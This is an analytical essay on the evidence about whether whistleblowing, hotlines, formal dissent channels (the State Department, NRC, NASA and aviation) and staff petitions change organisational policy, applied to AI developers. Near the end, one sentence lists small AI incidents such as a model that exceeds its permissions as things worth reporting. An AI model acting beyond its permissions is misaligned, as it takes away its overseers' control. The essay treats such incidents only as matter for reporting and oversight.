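Near and Miceli (1995), in *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, complained that research on what makes whistleblowers effective was "woefully absent". They counted whistleblowing as effective if the wrongdoing stopped within a reasonable time, at least partly because of the report. They expected success to depend on the whistleblower, the person who received the complaint, the wrongdoer, the kind of wrongdoing and the organisation. Most of the larger studies since then measure things such as who exposed a fraud or how many reports a hotline received,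 rather than whether reporting stopped the wrongdoing.

### Who exposed large frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) started with shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 against American companies with assets of at least $750 million. After removing dismissed suits, small settlements and other weak cases, they had 216 alleged frauds. They searched about 800 news articles per case to find who first brought each fraud to light. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's board or management.

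Employees exposed 17 percent of those 152 frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15 percent, journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each, and auditors about 10 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, exposed 7 percent. The figure for employees may be too low, because some of the journalists may have had secret tips from staff. Dyck and colleagues were also strict about whom they credited. The press called Sherron Watkins the whistleblower at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* because it had started the chain of events.

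Ten of the 27 employees who exposed a fraud concealed their identity. Of the 17 whose names became public, 14 said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Journalists who broke such stories fared better. Within a year, 18 percent of them had received a promotion, compared with 10 percent of colleagues in similar jobs, although the sample included only 17 journalists.

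Financial rewards seem to have made employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the American government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Such suits are most practical in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The rewards did not seem to attract baseless accusations, since weak lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, changed how often employees exposed frauds.

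Dyck and colleagues interpret the healthcare figure as an effect of money. But the False Claims Act also lets the employee file a lawsuit, which a court has to deal with. An employee elsewhere who writes to a manager or an agency may never hear back. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the reward and how much from access to a court.

Every fraud in the sample eventually came to light, so the study can't show how often employees tried to expose one and failed. It also leaves out frauds that boards stopped before anyone outside heard about them. Fraud is illegal, while releasing an AI model after limited testing may not break any law.

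### Hotlines and well-run companies

Internal reports are much more common than public exposures. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports that employees of more than 1,000 American listed companies made through one provider's hotlines. The subjects included harassment, theft, workplace safety and accounting.

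Companies whose staff used the hotline more had fewer legal problems afterwards. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a 2018 article by Stubben and Welch for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compared companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth. Their sample then held just over 900 companies.

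| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total value of settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

They found no sign that companies with more hotline reports also had more reports to regulators. They also pointed out that if serious problems produced both the hotline reports and the lawsuits, companies with more hotline reports should have had more lawsuits, but they had fewer.

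That rules out one alternative explanation but leaves a more awkward one, which is that good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits in other ways. Suppose hotlines have no effect on lawsuits, and that 100 well-run companies have four lawsuits each while 100 badly run ones have six each. If 80 of the well-run companies and 20 of the badly run ones use their hotlines heavily, the heavy users will average 4.4 lawsuits and the light users 5.6. Heavy use would then appear to prevent about a fifth of lawsuits.

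Stubben and Welch's results make this a real possibility. Heavy users were more profitable and older, and companies whose rules entrenched their managers were less likely to be heavy users. Research on individual employees also supports it. Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) examined internal reporting in two field studies and a laboratory study. They expected ethical leadership to affect whether people reported by changing how much they feared retaliation and how futile they thought reporting was. *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts*, the University of Michigan's summary of the research, says that supervisors and co-workers play a critical role in the decision. A high number of reports can therefore result from good management as well as cause good outcomes.

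A low number of reports is just as hard to interpret. In *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, which the hotline company NAVEX republished, Stubben and Welch note that many executive teams told compliance officers the goal was zero reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees that the hotline exists. Outsiders would therefore learn almost nothing from an AI developer's announcement that it had received no safety reports in a year.

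Lawsuits also measure the company's losses. An early warning may lead managers to fix a problem, or it may only give the company's lawyers more time to prepare. Lawsuits and settlements would not reflect harm to people who never sue.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at individual whistleblowers in more detail, using 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the reporting.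 When they could not settle a question for some cases, they gave a range.

These whistleblowers were mostly established people in large organisations. At least 90 percent were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. The average age was 45. At least 87 percent appeared to have a moral motive, although at least a third also seemed to have a grudge. Their reports succeeded anyway, so a company may be wrong to dismiss a warning because the person who gave it is resentful.

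Of the 30 whistleblowers, 57 to 67 percent faced retaliation. The most common forms were harassment (27 to 37 percent) and unjust dismissal (20 to 30 percent), and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped those of 17 to 30 percent. Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside. By the last report, at least 83 percent went outside. At least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on their reports. The wrongdoing usually went on for some time. In the 19 cases where it was continuous and had a known end, it lasted a median of about three years.

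Exposure did not necessarily reform the organisation either. In at least 67 percent of the cases, someone had already blown the whistle on the same organisation, and in at least 53 percent, someone did so again later. But these organisations were large, with a median of about 38,000 employees, and large organisations have more opportunities for both wrongdoing and reporting.

The shift towards outside recipients doesn't establish that internal channels fail, because of how the cases were chosen. In a hypothetical example, 100 employees report dangers to their managers, who fix 30 of the problems and ignore 70. Of the 70 employees they ignore, 60 give up and ten go to the press, and five of those ten become famous. A researcher who samples only from the famous five will find that internal reporting failed every time and the press succeeded every time. Yet managers fixed six times as many problems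 as the five famous cases exposed. The sample also leaves out the 60 people who gave up, who account for most of the failures.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample of 30 cases is small, includes only successful whistleblowers and favours famous ones. Sampling error alone could move the retaliation figure by more than 15 percentage points in either direction. To compensate for these limits, they compared each person's first and last reports and considered colleagues who had known about the problem and stayed silent. They also cite a 2019 study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips that found the same shift towards outside recipients without relying on famous cases. This makes the sequence more believable, but it doesn't give a success rate for either route.

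The paper ends with ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI, including financial rewards, protection from retaliation and anonymous reporting. The 30 cases support protection more directly than rewards, since only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker base their case for rewards mainly on experiments and economic theory.

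### Asking everyone who reported

A survey of an organisation's whole staff can reach people whose reports never became news. The best example is *Clean as a whistle* (Brown and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed 17,778 people in 46 organisations, mostly public bodies, in Australia and New Zealand. About 5,000 had reported wrongdoing, and another 3,600 were managers or compliance staff who described a case that someone else had reported.

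Among ordinary employees who had reported something, 37 percent said the organisation had found wrongdoing and dealt with it at least partly. At least 41 percent said their report had led to some change, such as new procedures, training or disciplinary action. The managers and compliance staff gave higher figures for the cases they described, 56 and 63 percent. Employees were less likely to know how an investigation had ended, which probably explains part of the gap. Employees who don't learn that a problem was fixed may believe nothing happened and may not report the next one.

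These results are much better than the famous cases would suggest, but Brown and colleagues think their sample probably consists mostly of organisations that already had a strong interest in whistleblowing. Bullying was the most common concern, and dangers to public health, safety or the environment were the least common. A manager who would discipline a bully might still refuse to postpone a product over such a danger.

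Estimates of how often reporting leads to harm differ widely, mainly because the studies count different people and different kinds of harm.

| Source | People | Kind of harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Named employees who exposed large frauds | Dismissal, forced resignation or significantly changed duties | 82% |
| Beri and Baker | Well-known whistleblowers | Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
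| Brown and colleagues | Staff who reported wrongdoing | Bad treatment by managers or colleagues | 42% |
| Brown and colleagues | Cases that managers and compliance staff described | Bad treatment by managers or colleagues | 34% |

If stress and isolation count as well, the share among the Australian and New Zealand staff rises to 81.6 percent, according to HRM Online. That is close to the 82 percent at the top of the table, but the two figures cover very different experiences.

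Nearly half of the reports in the survey mixed a public concern with a personal grievance, and these reports went worse. Managers and compliance staff said the reporter was mistreated in 54 percent of the mixed cases they described. Brown and colleagues suggest that managers can mistake a mixed report for a simple workplace dispute and handle it through the wrong process. The same could easily happen to a researcher at an AI developer who objects to a skipped test while also contesting a poor performance review.

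Written rules did little to predict how organisations behaved. Brown and colleagues cite an early analysis in which whistleblowers were at least as likely to receive support where the official policy was weak as where it was strong. Laws were also of limited help. Griffith University's *Most deserving whistleblowers get no protection, new research shows* (2021) reported a later analysis of more than 1,300 cases from the same research project, in which more than half of the people who suffered serious repercussions received no remedy.

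### When the policy is legal

Many objections at an AI developer concern decisions that break no rule. A researcher may think the company should test for another month or refuse a military customer. There is no wrongdoing to prove in such cases, so the researcher has to persuade managers to change their minds.

Managers tend not to welcome challenges to existing policy. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) distinguishes challenging voice, which seeks to change a policy or practice, from supportive voice, which defends the existing one. It reports three studies, which the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises. In the first, which used data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, people who used challenging voice received worse performance ratings. In the second, 45 business students and working professionals played a manager and read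 what an employee had said. They judged the challenging employee less loyal and more threatening, and were less willing to adopt the employee's ideas. In the third, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how a bookshop chain would supply a new music department. Team leaders again gave lower ratings and less support to members who challenged them.

The second study best separates the message from the person, because participants had never met the employee. It suggests that poor work alone doesn't explain the poor ratings given to people who challenge policy. It also means that a safety objection starts at a disadvantage, since it almost always challenges something.

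The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* describes research on employees' warnings about risk and objections to how things were done. Employees who felt close to their leaders were no more likely to raise such concerns, and the leaders were no more receptive to them.

Staff can also organise, as activists outside a company do. In a 2016 review, *Social Activism in and Around Organizations*, Briscoe and Gupta compared activists who work for the organisation they want to change with activists who don't. Employees know how the organisation makes decisions and can argue with the people who make them, but they depend on it for a living. Outsiders can be more disruptive because the company can't dismiss them. Briscoe and Gupta also pointed out that a campaign may change companies it never targeted. For example,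 a rival AI developer might quietly adopt a safeguard that staff elsewhere demanded.

The evidence on which demands succeed comes mainly from outside campaigns. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) used newspaper reports to study boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation and sales were already declining. According to CorpComms Magazine's *It's time to talk to the activists* (2021), King found that about one in four boycotts covered by the national media succeeded. That figure excludes boycotts that no newspaper covered, which presumably succeeded less often.

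Boycotts put pressure on a company mainly by damaging its reputation, and seldom by reducing its sales. King found that consumers rarely change what they buy, even when they say they support a boycott. Boycotts can also lead politicians to distance themselves from the company. Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* describes a study in which boycotts led politicians to refund a significantly larger share of a company's campaign contributions. A public petition by staff could work in a similar way, by making people whose support the company needs less willing to associate with it.

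### Conditions under which dissent changes policy

Six conditions seem to make dissent more likely to change a company's policy. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and none of it comes from comparing AI developers.

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | King's boycotts | Moderate, but only for disputes that reached a newspaper |
| Agreement with some leaders' interests | Burris's field study and experiments | Moderate for getting a hearing, weak for changing policy |
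| Outside allies | Campaign groups in boycotts, newspapers in fraud cases | Fairly weak, because allies also bring publicity |
| A body able to compel a reply | Healthcare frauds under the False Claims Act | Fairly weak, because the same law pays rewards |
| Staff who are hard to replace | Gehlbach's bargaining model, and financial analysts who exposed frauds | Weak and mostly theoretical |
| A specific demand | Reports that mixed public concerns with grievances | Weak and indirect |

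Seeking publicity can conflict with winning leaders' agreement. A researcher who argues that a delay would protect the product's reputation may win over an executive who cares about sales. If the researcher then goes to the press, the same executive may start to feel threatened. This is a reason to try private persuasion first if there is time. Publicity may also be becoming less effective. King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that companies now face so many boycotts that they might do better to wait until attention moves on.

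Allies are useful partly because journalists already know them. King told the Kellogg School of Management that formally organised groups were much better than others at attracting coverage. News outlets also need to be strong enough to withstand pressure. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, daily news outlets exposed 11 frauds, ten of them in *The Wall Street Journal* or *The New York Times*. Before *Fortune* published its first critical article on Enron, three of the company's executives flew to New York to try to change the editors' minds.

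The argument that irreplaceable staff have more influence rests mostly on bargaining theory, in which leaders have to offer more when they would lose more from departures. In the closest available data, half of the analysts who exposed a fraud held a place in a leading industry ranking, compared with about 10 percent of other analysts covering the same companies. But analysts don't work for the companies they criticise. Most of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were mid-level or senior, and more than half of the group still suffered retaliation. A company that can't replace a whole research team may still be able to manage without any one member.

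Success is hard to measure unless the demand is specific, because nobody can say afterwards whether a company agreed to "take safety seriously". Specific demands may also succeed more often, because a manager can grant one without conceding a general argument, but none of these studies compared specific demands with vague ones.

A body that can compel a reply also needs enough staff to read what it receives. The SEC can investigate and penalise companies, and its whistleblower programme pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. In the 2024 financial year, it received about 25,000 tips and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Many of the other tips were probably of little use, but critics cited by Beri and Baker say only 30 to 50 staff sort the tips, or at least 500 each a year.

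## Dissent channels in diplomacy, nuclear regulation, spaceflight and aviation

Some public bodies have tried to ensure that dissent reaches someone who has to deal with it. American diplomats can write to the secretary of state, and staff at the US nuclear regulator who think a decision is wrong can ask a panel of colleagues to review it. NASA has engineers whose authority doesn't come from mission managers. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a body that neither employs nor licenses them.

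### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel grew out of the Vietnam War. In November 1970, more than 50 diplomats signed a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers opposing the invasion of Cambodia. Someone leaked it, and President Nixon phoned a senior official to demand that the department fire the signatories. The department kept them, and in February 1971 it gave officers the right to submit a dissenting statement, as Berndt and Holzer recount in *The State Department Dissent Channel*.

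At first, nobody had to respond to these statements. The chair of the Open Forum, a group of younger officers who brought new ideas to the secretary, objected and asked for a named office to distribute and answer dissents. In April 1972 the department formally created the channel and gave that job to the Policy Planning Staff, which works directly for the secretary.

According to *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (Congressional Research Service, 2017), the Policy Planning Staff passes each dissent message to the secretary and a few other senior officials. The staff has two working days to acknowledge the message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply, which the Open Forum must clear. The rules forbid reprisals, and the department's inspector general investigates misuse of the channel. The department keeps the messages but doesn't publish them. The State Department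 (1998) version of the rules barred contractors from using the channel.

Diplomats rarely use the US State Department's Dissent Channel. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files from 1972 to 2017, an average of almost nine a year.

The messages that became public seldom changed policy. In April 1971, before the channel formally existed, Consul General Archer Blood sent a dissent from Dhaka urging the United States to act against the Pakistani military's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The Nixon administration kept its policy and reassigned Blood to Washington. The Congressional Research Service found no sign of a policy shift after messages about Iraq in 2003 and 2004, a message from 51 diplomats about Syria in 2016, or one that nearly 1,000 reportedly endorsed against the 2017 travel ban. The exception is a 1992 message about Bosnia, which some people credit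 with helping bring about the Dayton peace agreement three years later. That message also leaked, so publicity may have contributed.

Berndt and Holzer are more positive, writing that messages have prompted policy reviews, changed timetables and influenced how leaders thought about a problem years later. Their recent examples are classified, so outsiders can't check them, and Holzer used to oversee the channel. But leaked messages are probably a poor sample. Diplomats are most likely to leak a dissent about a famous policy the president is already committed to, and the channel may do better on smaller questions that get no press coverage.

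Recent events show how much the channel depends on the people at the top. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reported on an award for officers who had sent a dissent against dismantling the US Agency for International Development (USAID). One of them said the secretary of state, who should enforce the deadline for replying, had publicly denied that the message existed. According to the award text, the message prompted inquiries in Congress, but another signatory described the effort as apparently fruitless.

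The department has also added "fidelity" to its criteria for promotion. According to *Fidelity Dissent and Hypocrisy*, by Nepal, a vice president of the diplomats' union, the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), officers must resolve uncertainty "on the side of fidelity to one's chain of command". Nepal thinks the criterion discourages dissent. In *Trust is Gone* (2026), AFSA's survey of its members, some diplomats described pressure to match their reporting to Washington's views and said that unwelcome news went unreported. AFSA sent the survey to 6,400 people and received 1,061 replies, according to CBS News in *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026). A department adviser dismissed the respondents as "disgruntled employees". With a response rate of about 17 percent, the survey can't show how common the problem is. It does suggest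 that a ban on reprisals gives employees limited reassurance when their employer can still reward agreement with promotion.

### Differing Professional Opinions at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants in the United States. Its staff can object to a draft through the "non-concurrence process". Once the agency has settled its position, they can file a Differing Professional Opinion. The NRC (2023) rules set out these steps:

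1. The employee normally tries to settle the matter informally, then files a form explaining the agency's position, the objection, the likely consequences and an alternative.
2. A programme manager screens the form and may bring the two sides together to look for a quick solution.
3. A panel, normally of three people, takes the case. One comes from a list supplied by the dissenter, if there is one. The chair can't be the dissenter's direct supervisor, and people who helped to form the disputed position should stay off the panel where possible.
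4. The panel agrees a short summary of the issues with the dissenter, investigates, and writes a report.
5. A senior manager, such as an office director, issues a written decision with reasons. The panel's conclusions don't bind this manager.
6. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners who run the agency.

The agency aimed to finish the first five steps within 135 business days and an appeal within another 77, or about ten months altogether. Contractors can file an opinion but can't appeal. An employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file the opinion as a surrogate and relay messages. Any dissenter can ask the agency to consider publishing the file at the end of the process.

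Under the rules, panels must also ignore the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives. This addresses a problem seen in the Australian and New Zealand survey, where reports that mixed a public concern with a personal grievance went worse than others.

Panels sometimes agree with the dissenter. In one case, the dissenter objected that NRC staff had accepted a nuclear plant operator's review of how far a problem with radioactive waste shipments extended. The panel could not understand why the staff had accepted it, and found the objection substantiated (NRC, *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report*, 2018).

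The process has been slow, though. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The reactor's licence allowed it to run for up to ten days with one generator. The NRC granted the owner's requests for 21 days and then 62, and staff filed formal dissents. If the agency had taken 135 business days to decide such a case, its decision would have come about four months after the 62 days ended.

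Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reviewed both processes for the NRC and collected more than 400 concerns from staff, managers and outsiders. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not be used to test the others. Interviewees broadly agreed that the NRC would keep the processes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to express their views and get a response. They also thought the number of dissents was a poor measure of success, for much the same reasons that the number of hotline reports is.

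Both observations are reasonable, but the agency still has no way to show that the processes improve safety. The other organisations in Harrison's comparison had the same problem. NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Food and Drug Administration used only staff surveys to measure how well their dissent processes worked.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for handling Differing Professional Opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21 (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). Its target for non-concurrences is now 11 to 15 days. Congress had told the agency to keep delays proportionate to a dissent's safety significance, and a presidential order had called for faster licensing. Staff now rank each dissent by safety importance, check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue, and work on the case full time.

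Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said the reviews would be just as thorough. The agency had tried the new approach on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. These trials are little evidence of how it will handle harder cases. Under the old rules, a panel had 75 business days just to write its report. Staff use the two processes about ten times a year or less, so it may take several years to learn whether speed has made the reviews worse. The ranking is also risky because the dispute is often about how dangerous the problem is. If a problem is ranked too low, the dissent will receive little attention because of the same misjudgment the dissenter was trying to correct.

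### NASA before and after two accidents

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA in a conference call not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. No shuttle had flown with its O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was far below that. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk privately with their engineers, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

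The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who gave the final approval did not know about Thiokol's original advice or the engineers' continued opposition. Lower-level NASA managers had treated the question as settled and hadn't told them. In terms of the five-part test, the warning reached only people who had a launch to deliver.

The engineers also had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although NASA's practice had been to ask contractors to show that a flight was safe. They had some evidence that the seals worked worse in the cold, but not enough to prove that the seals would fail, and the managers treated this gap as a reason to launch.

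In 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and engineers assessing the damage wanted images of the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images and eight missed opportunities to pursue them. Managers asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images, found nobody who would claim one, and dropped the request. Rodney Rocha, one of the lead engineers, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it. *Columbia* broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

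The engineers needed images to show that Columbia's wing was damaged, but they could not get them without first showing that they were needed. A dissent channel would have helped only if it had the authority to order the images.

NASA had set up a new safety office after *Challenger*, but the board found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money, so they were less independent than they looked on paper. It recommended a separate technical authority, funded from headquarters and not responsible for schedules or costs. This authority would own the technical requirements, decide on any waiver (permission to fly without meeting a requirement), and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

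NASA's engineering, safety and medical officers now have a line of authority separate from that of mission managers. If the two sides can't agree, they jointly present their positions to the next level of management, and the dispute can go all the way to NASA's administrator. They normally resolve it before the disputed action is taken, but a mission manager may go ahead in the meantime after telling the next level up.

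The arrangement had a public test in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, listened to them and decided to launch, and *Discovery* landed safely. Neither official had fought the decision further, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle.

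Unlike in 1986, the person making the decision knew about the objections and gave reasons for rejecting them. Shuttles with damaged O-rings had also landed safely before *Challenger*, so the safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right. The case shows that the administrator can overrule the technical authority.

### Confidential reports from pilots

The Aviation Safety Reporting System deals with mistakes and hazards more than with disputed decisions. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

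The FAA began collecting safety reports in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over as a third party, with funding from the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports. Analysts read them, sometimes phone the reporter for details, and then remove identifying information. They send the reporter a receipt, alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards, and add many of the reports to a public database.

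People who file reports also get limited immunity. The FAA may still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the person sent the report within ten days, and the FAA hasn't found them in violation during the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

The system receives about 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. Researchers and regulators use them to find problems such as confusing charts or runway signs. The totals can't show how common an error is, because reporting is voluntary and pilots who think someone noticed their mistake have the most to gain from filing a report.

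The volume of aviation reports is thousands of times higher than at the State Department or the NRC, and immunity explains only part of the difference. A pilot can also describe a near miss without telling a superior that a decision was wrong. If speaking up is modeled as a bet, immunity turns part of the expected penalty into a benefit. It would help a researcher who reports someone else's decision less, because they have no penalty of their own to escape.

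### Getting a reply and stopping an action

| | Does information arrive? | Is the receiver independent? | Must someone answer? | Is there a judgement? | Can consequences follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent Channel | Yes, in a few messages a year | No | Yes, within 30–60 working days | Only by the department's own leaders | Only if those leaders choose |
| Differing Professional Opinion | Yes, in a few cases a year | The panel mostly, the final decision-maker less so | Yes, in writing | Yes, with an appeal | A manager can change the position |
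| NASA's technical authority | Yes, through reviews and formal dissents | Largely | Yes, at the next level up | Yes | It can refuse a waiver, but the administrator can overrule it |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Yes, in about 100,000 reports a year | Yes | No, beyond a receipt | No | Only if the FAA or an airline acts |

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of the most advanced AI. It distinguishes channels that only report dissent to leaders from channels that try to resolve it. It recommends a resolution process modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, because the most important disputes would probably be technical.

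A process can resolve a dispute too late to prevent harm. In the invented case of a model launch nine days away, the company would release the model before even the NRC's fastest new deadline of 11 business days. A reply that late could improve the next launch but couldn't prevent harm from this one. A dissent about an imminent and irreversible action therefore needs a temporary hold on that action as well as a right to a reply.

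The person who raises the alarm could impose that hold. Toyota lets anyone on its production line pull a cord to stop the line while someone deals with a problem. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar power for technical staff during the training of an AI model, with longer pauses needing more senior approval. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use the power for sabotage. A one-hour pause limits that damage, and a company could limit it further by having staff request a pause from a separate team that must review the request quickly.

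### What a private AI company could copy

The easiest feature to copy comes from the State Department's procedures for approving documents. When offices can't agree on a proposal, the office in charge must show the dissenting memo to the superior who will decide. A company could require the same for every model launch. This rule would have directly addressed the failure before the *Challenger* launch, because the officials approving the launch would have read the engineers' advice. It applies before the decision, when changing course is easiest, and needs no new department.

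A company could also adopt much of the NRC's process. An AI developer can let a dissenter choose one member of a panel, agree on the issues in writing, set a deadline, and require the decision-maker to explain any departure from the panel's advice. Surrogates would be less effective in a small team.

Adopting NASA's technical authority model would take more power from executives. A developer could put someone outside the product teams in charge of its safety framework, and a launch team would need a waiver from that person to skip a required test. The team should have to show that skipping the test was safe. The role's budget and pay would need to be separate from the launch, given what the *Columbia* board found about safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme. But the chief executive could still overrule that person or abolish the role unless the company's board or a law prevented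 it.

Other features depend on being part of government. Federal agencies have inspectors general, answer to Congress, and must consider public requests for their records. A company has none of these by default. Only a regulator can waive a legal penalty, as the FAA does for pilots, although a company can promise not to discipline staff who promptly report their own mistakes. Even in government, legal protection is uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the federal office that handles whistleblower complaints calls it "untested" whether the law protects people who use dissent channels.

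A panel also needs a standard to judge against. The NRC requires applicants to show that a reactor design would suffer a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, and engineers have decades of experience with the components. AI developers have no comparably reliable way to calculate the chance that a new model will help someone carry out a serious attack, so a panel would often have to choose between competing forecasts. The *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents suggest that the default matters most in such cases, because the side that has to prove its point will usually lose.

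The aviation system depends on frequent small incidents that resemble the causes of large ones. AI developers have many small failures to report, such as a model that exceeds its permissions or a safeguard that somebody forgot to switch on. Reports of these could reveal weak procedures long before a disaster. They may reveal less about dangers that appear only when a model becomes much more capable, since no earlier model would have produced a near miss. A single company would struggle to hide the identity of reporters. A third party collecting reports from several developers could better protect reporters' identities and warn one company about a mistake that another had already made.

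## Petitions, refusals and resignations at AI developers

Staff at AI developers have seldom had a review panel or a technical authority to turn to. When they objected to a company's direction, they mostly signed letters, refused assignments or left. Some of these acts came shortly before large changes in company policy, but their effect is hard to isolate because customers, governments and rivals were usually pressing the same companies at the same time.

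### Google and Project Maven

Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that began in 2017 by using AI to identify objects in drone footage. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the work and enforce a policy against ever building warfare technology. Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees resigned over the contract. According to Bloomberg, nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win secret government work, and the company postponed the feature.

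In June 2018 Google told staff that it would let the contract lapse the following year. Days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The principles allowed other military work, so they gave staff less than the letter had asked for. They may still have contributed to Google's decision in October to withdraw from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles, and that it lacked some of the certifications the contract required.

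The staff had a lot of leverage. Few people had their skills, other companies wanted to hire them, and the leaked letter embarrassed a company that depends on public trust in its consumer products. Giving in also cost the company little, since the initial contract was worth about $9 million according to press reports, although some executives hoped it would lead to far more.

Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security. Google had written the pledge and could remove it without asking the staff who had campaigned for it.

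The 2018 campaign changed what Google did for several years, but Maven continued with other contractors and the military still got the technology. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* describes a 2026 demonstration in which Maven handled every step from choosing a target to using lethal force. It also cites an estimate that the system lets 20 people do targeting work that used to take 2,000.

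### Letters about military use in 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to hold to the same limits. The signatories wanted to stop the Pentagon from playing the companies off against one another.

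On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. OpenAI said the agreement respected both limits, but critics thought the wording left room for surveillance. Within days the company added explicit language on domestic surveillance, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement. The added language was a specific concession, but many users were also deleting ChatGPT in protest that week, so staff pressure was only part of the reason for it.

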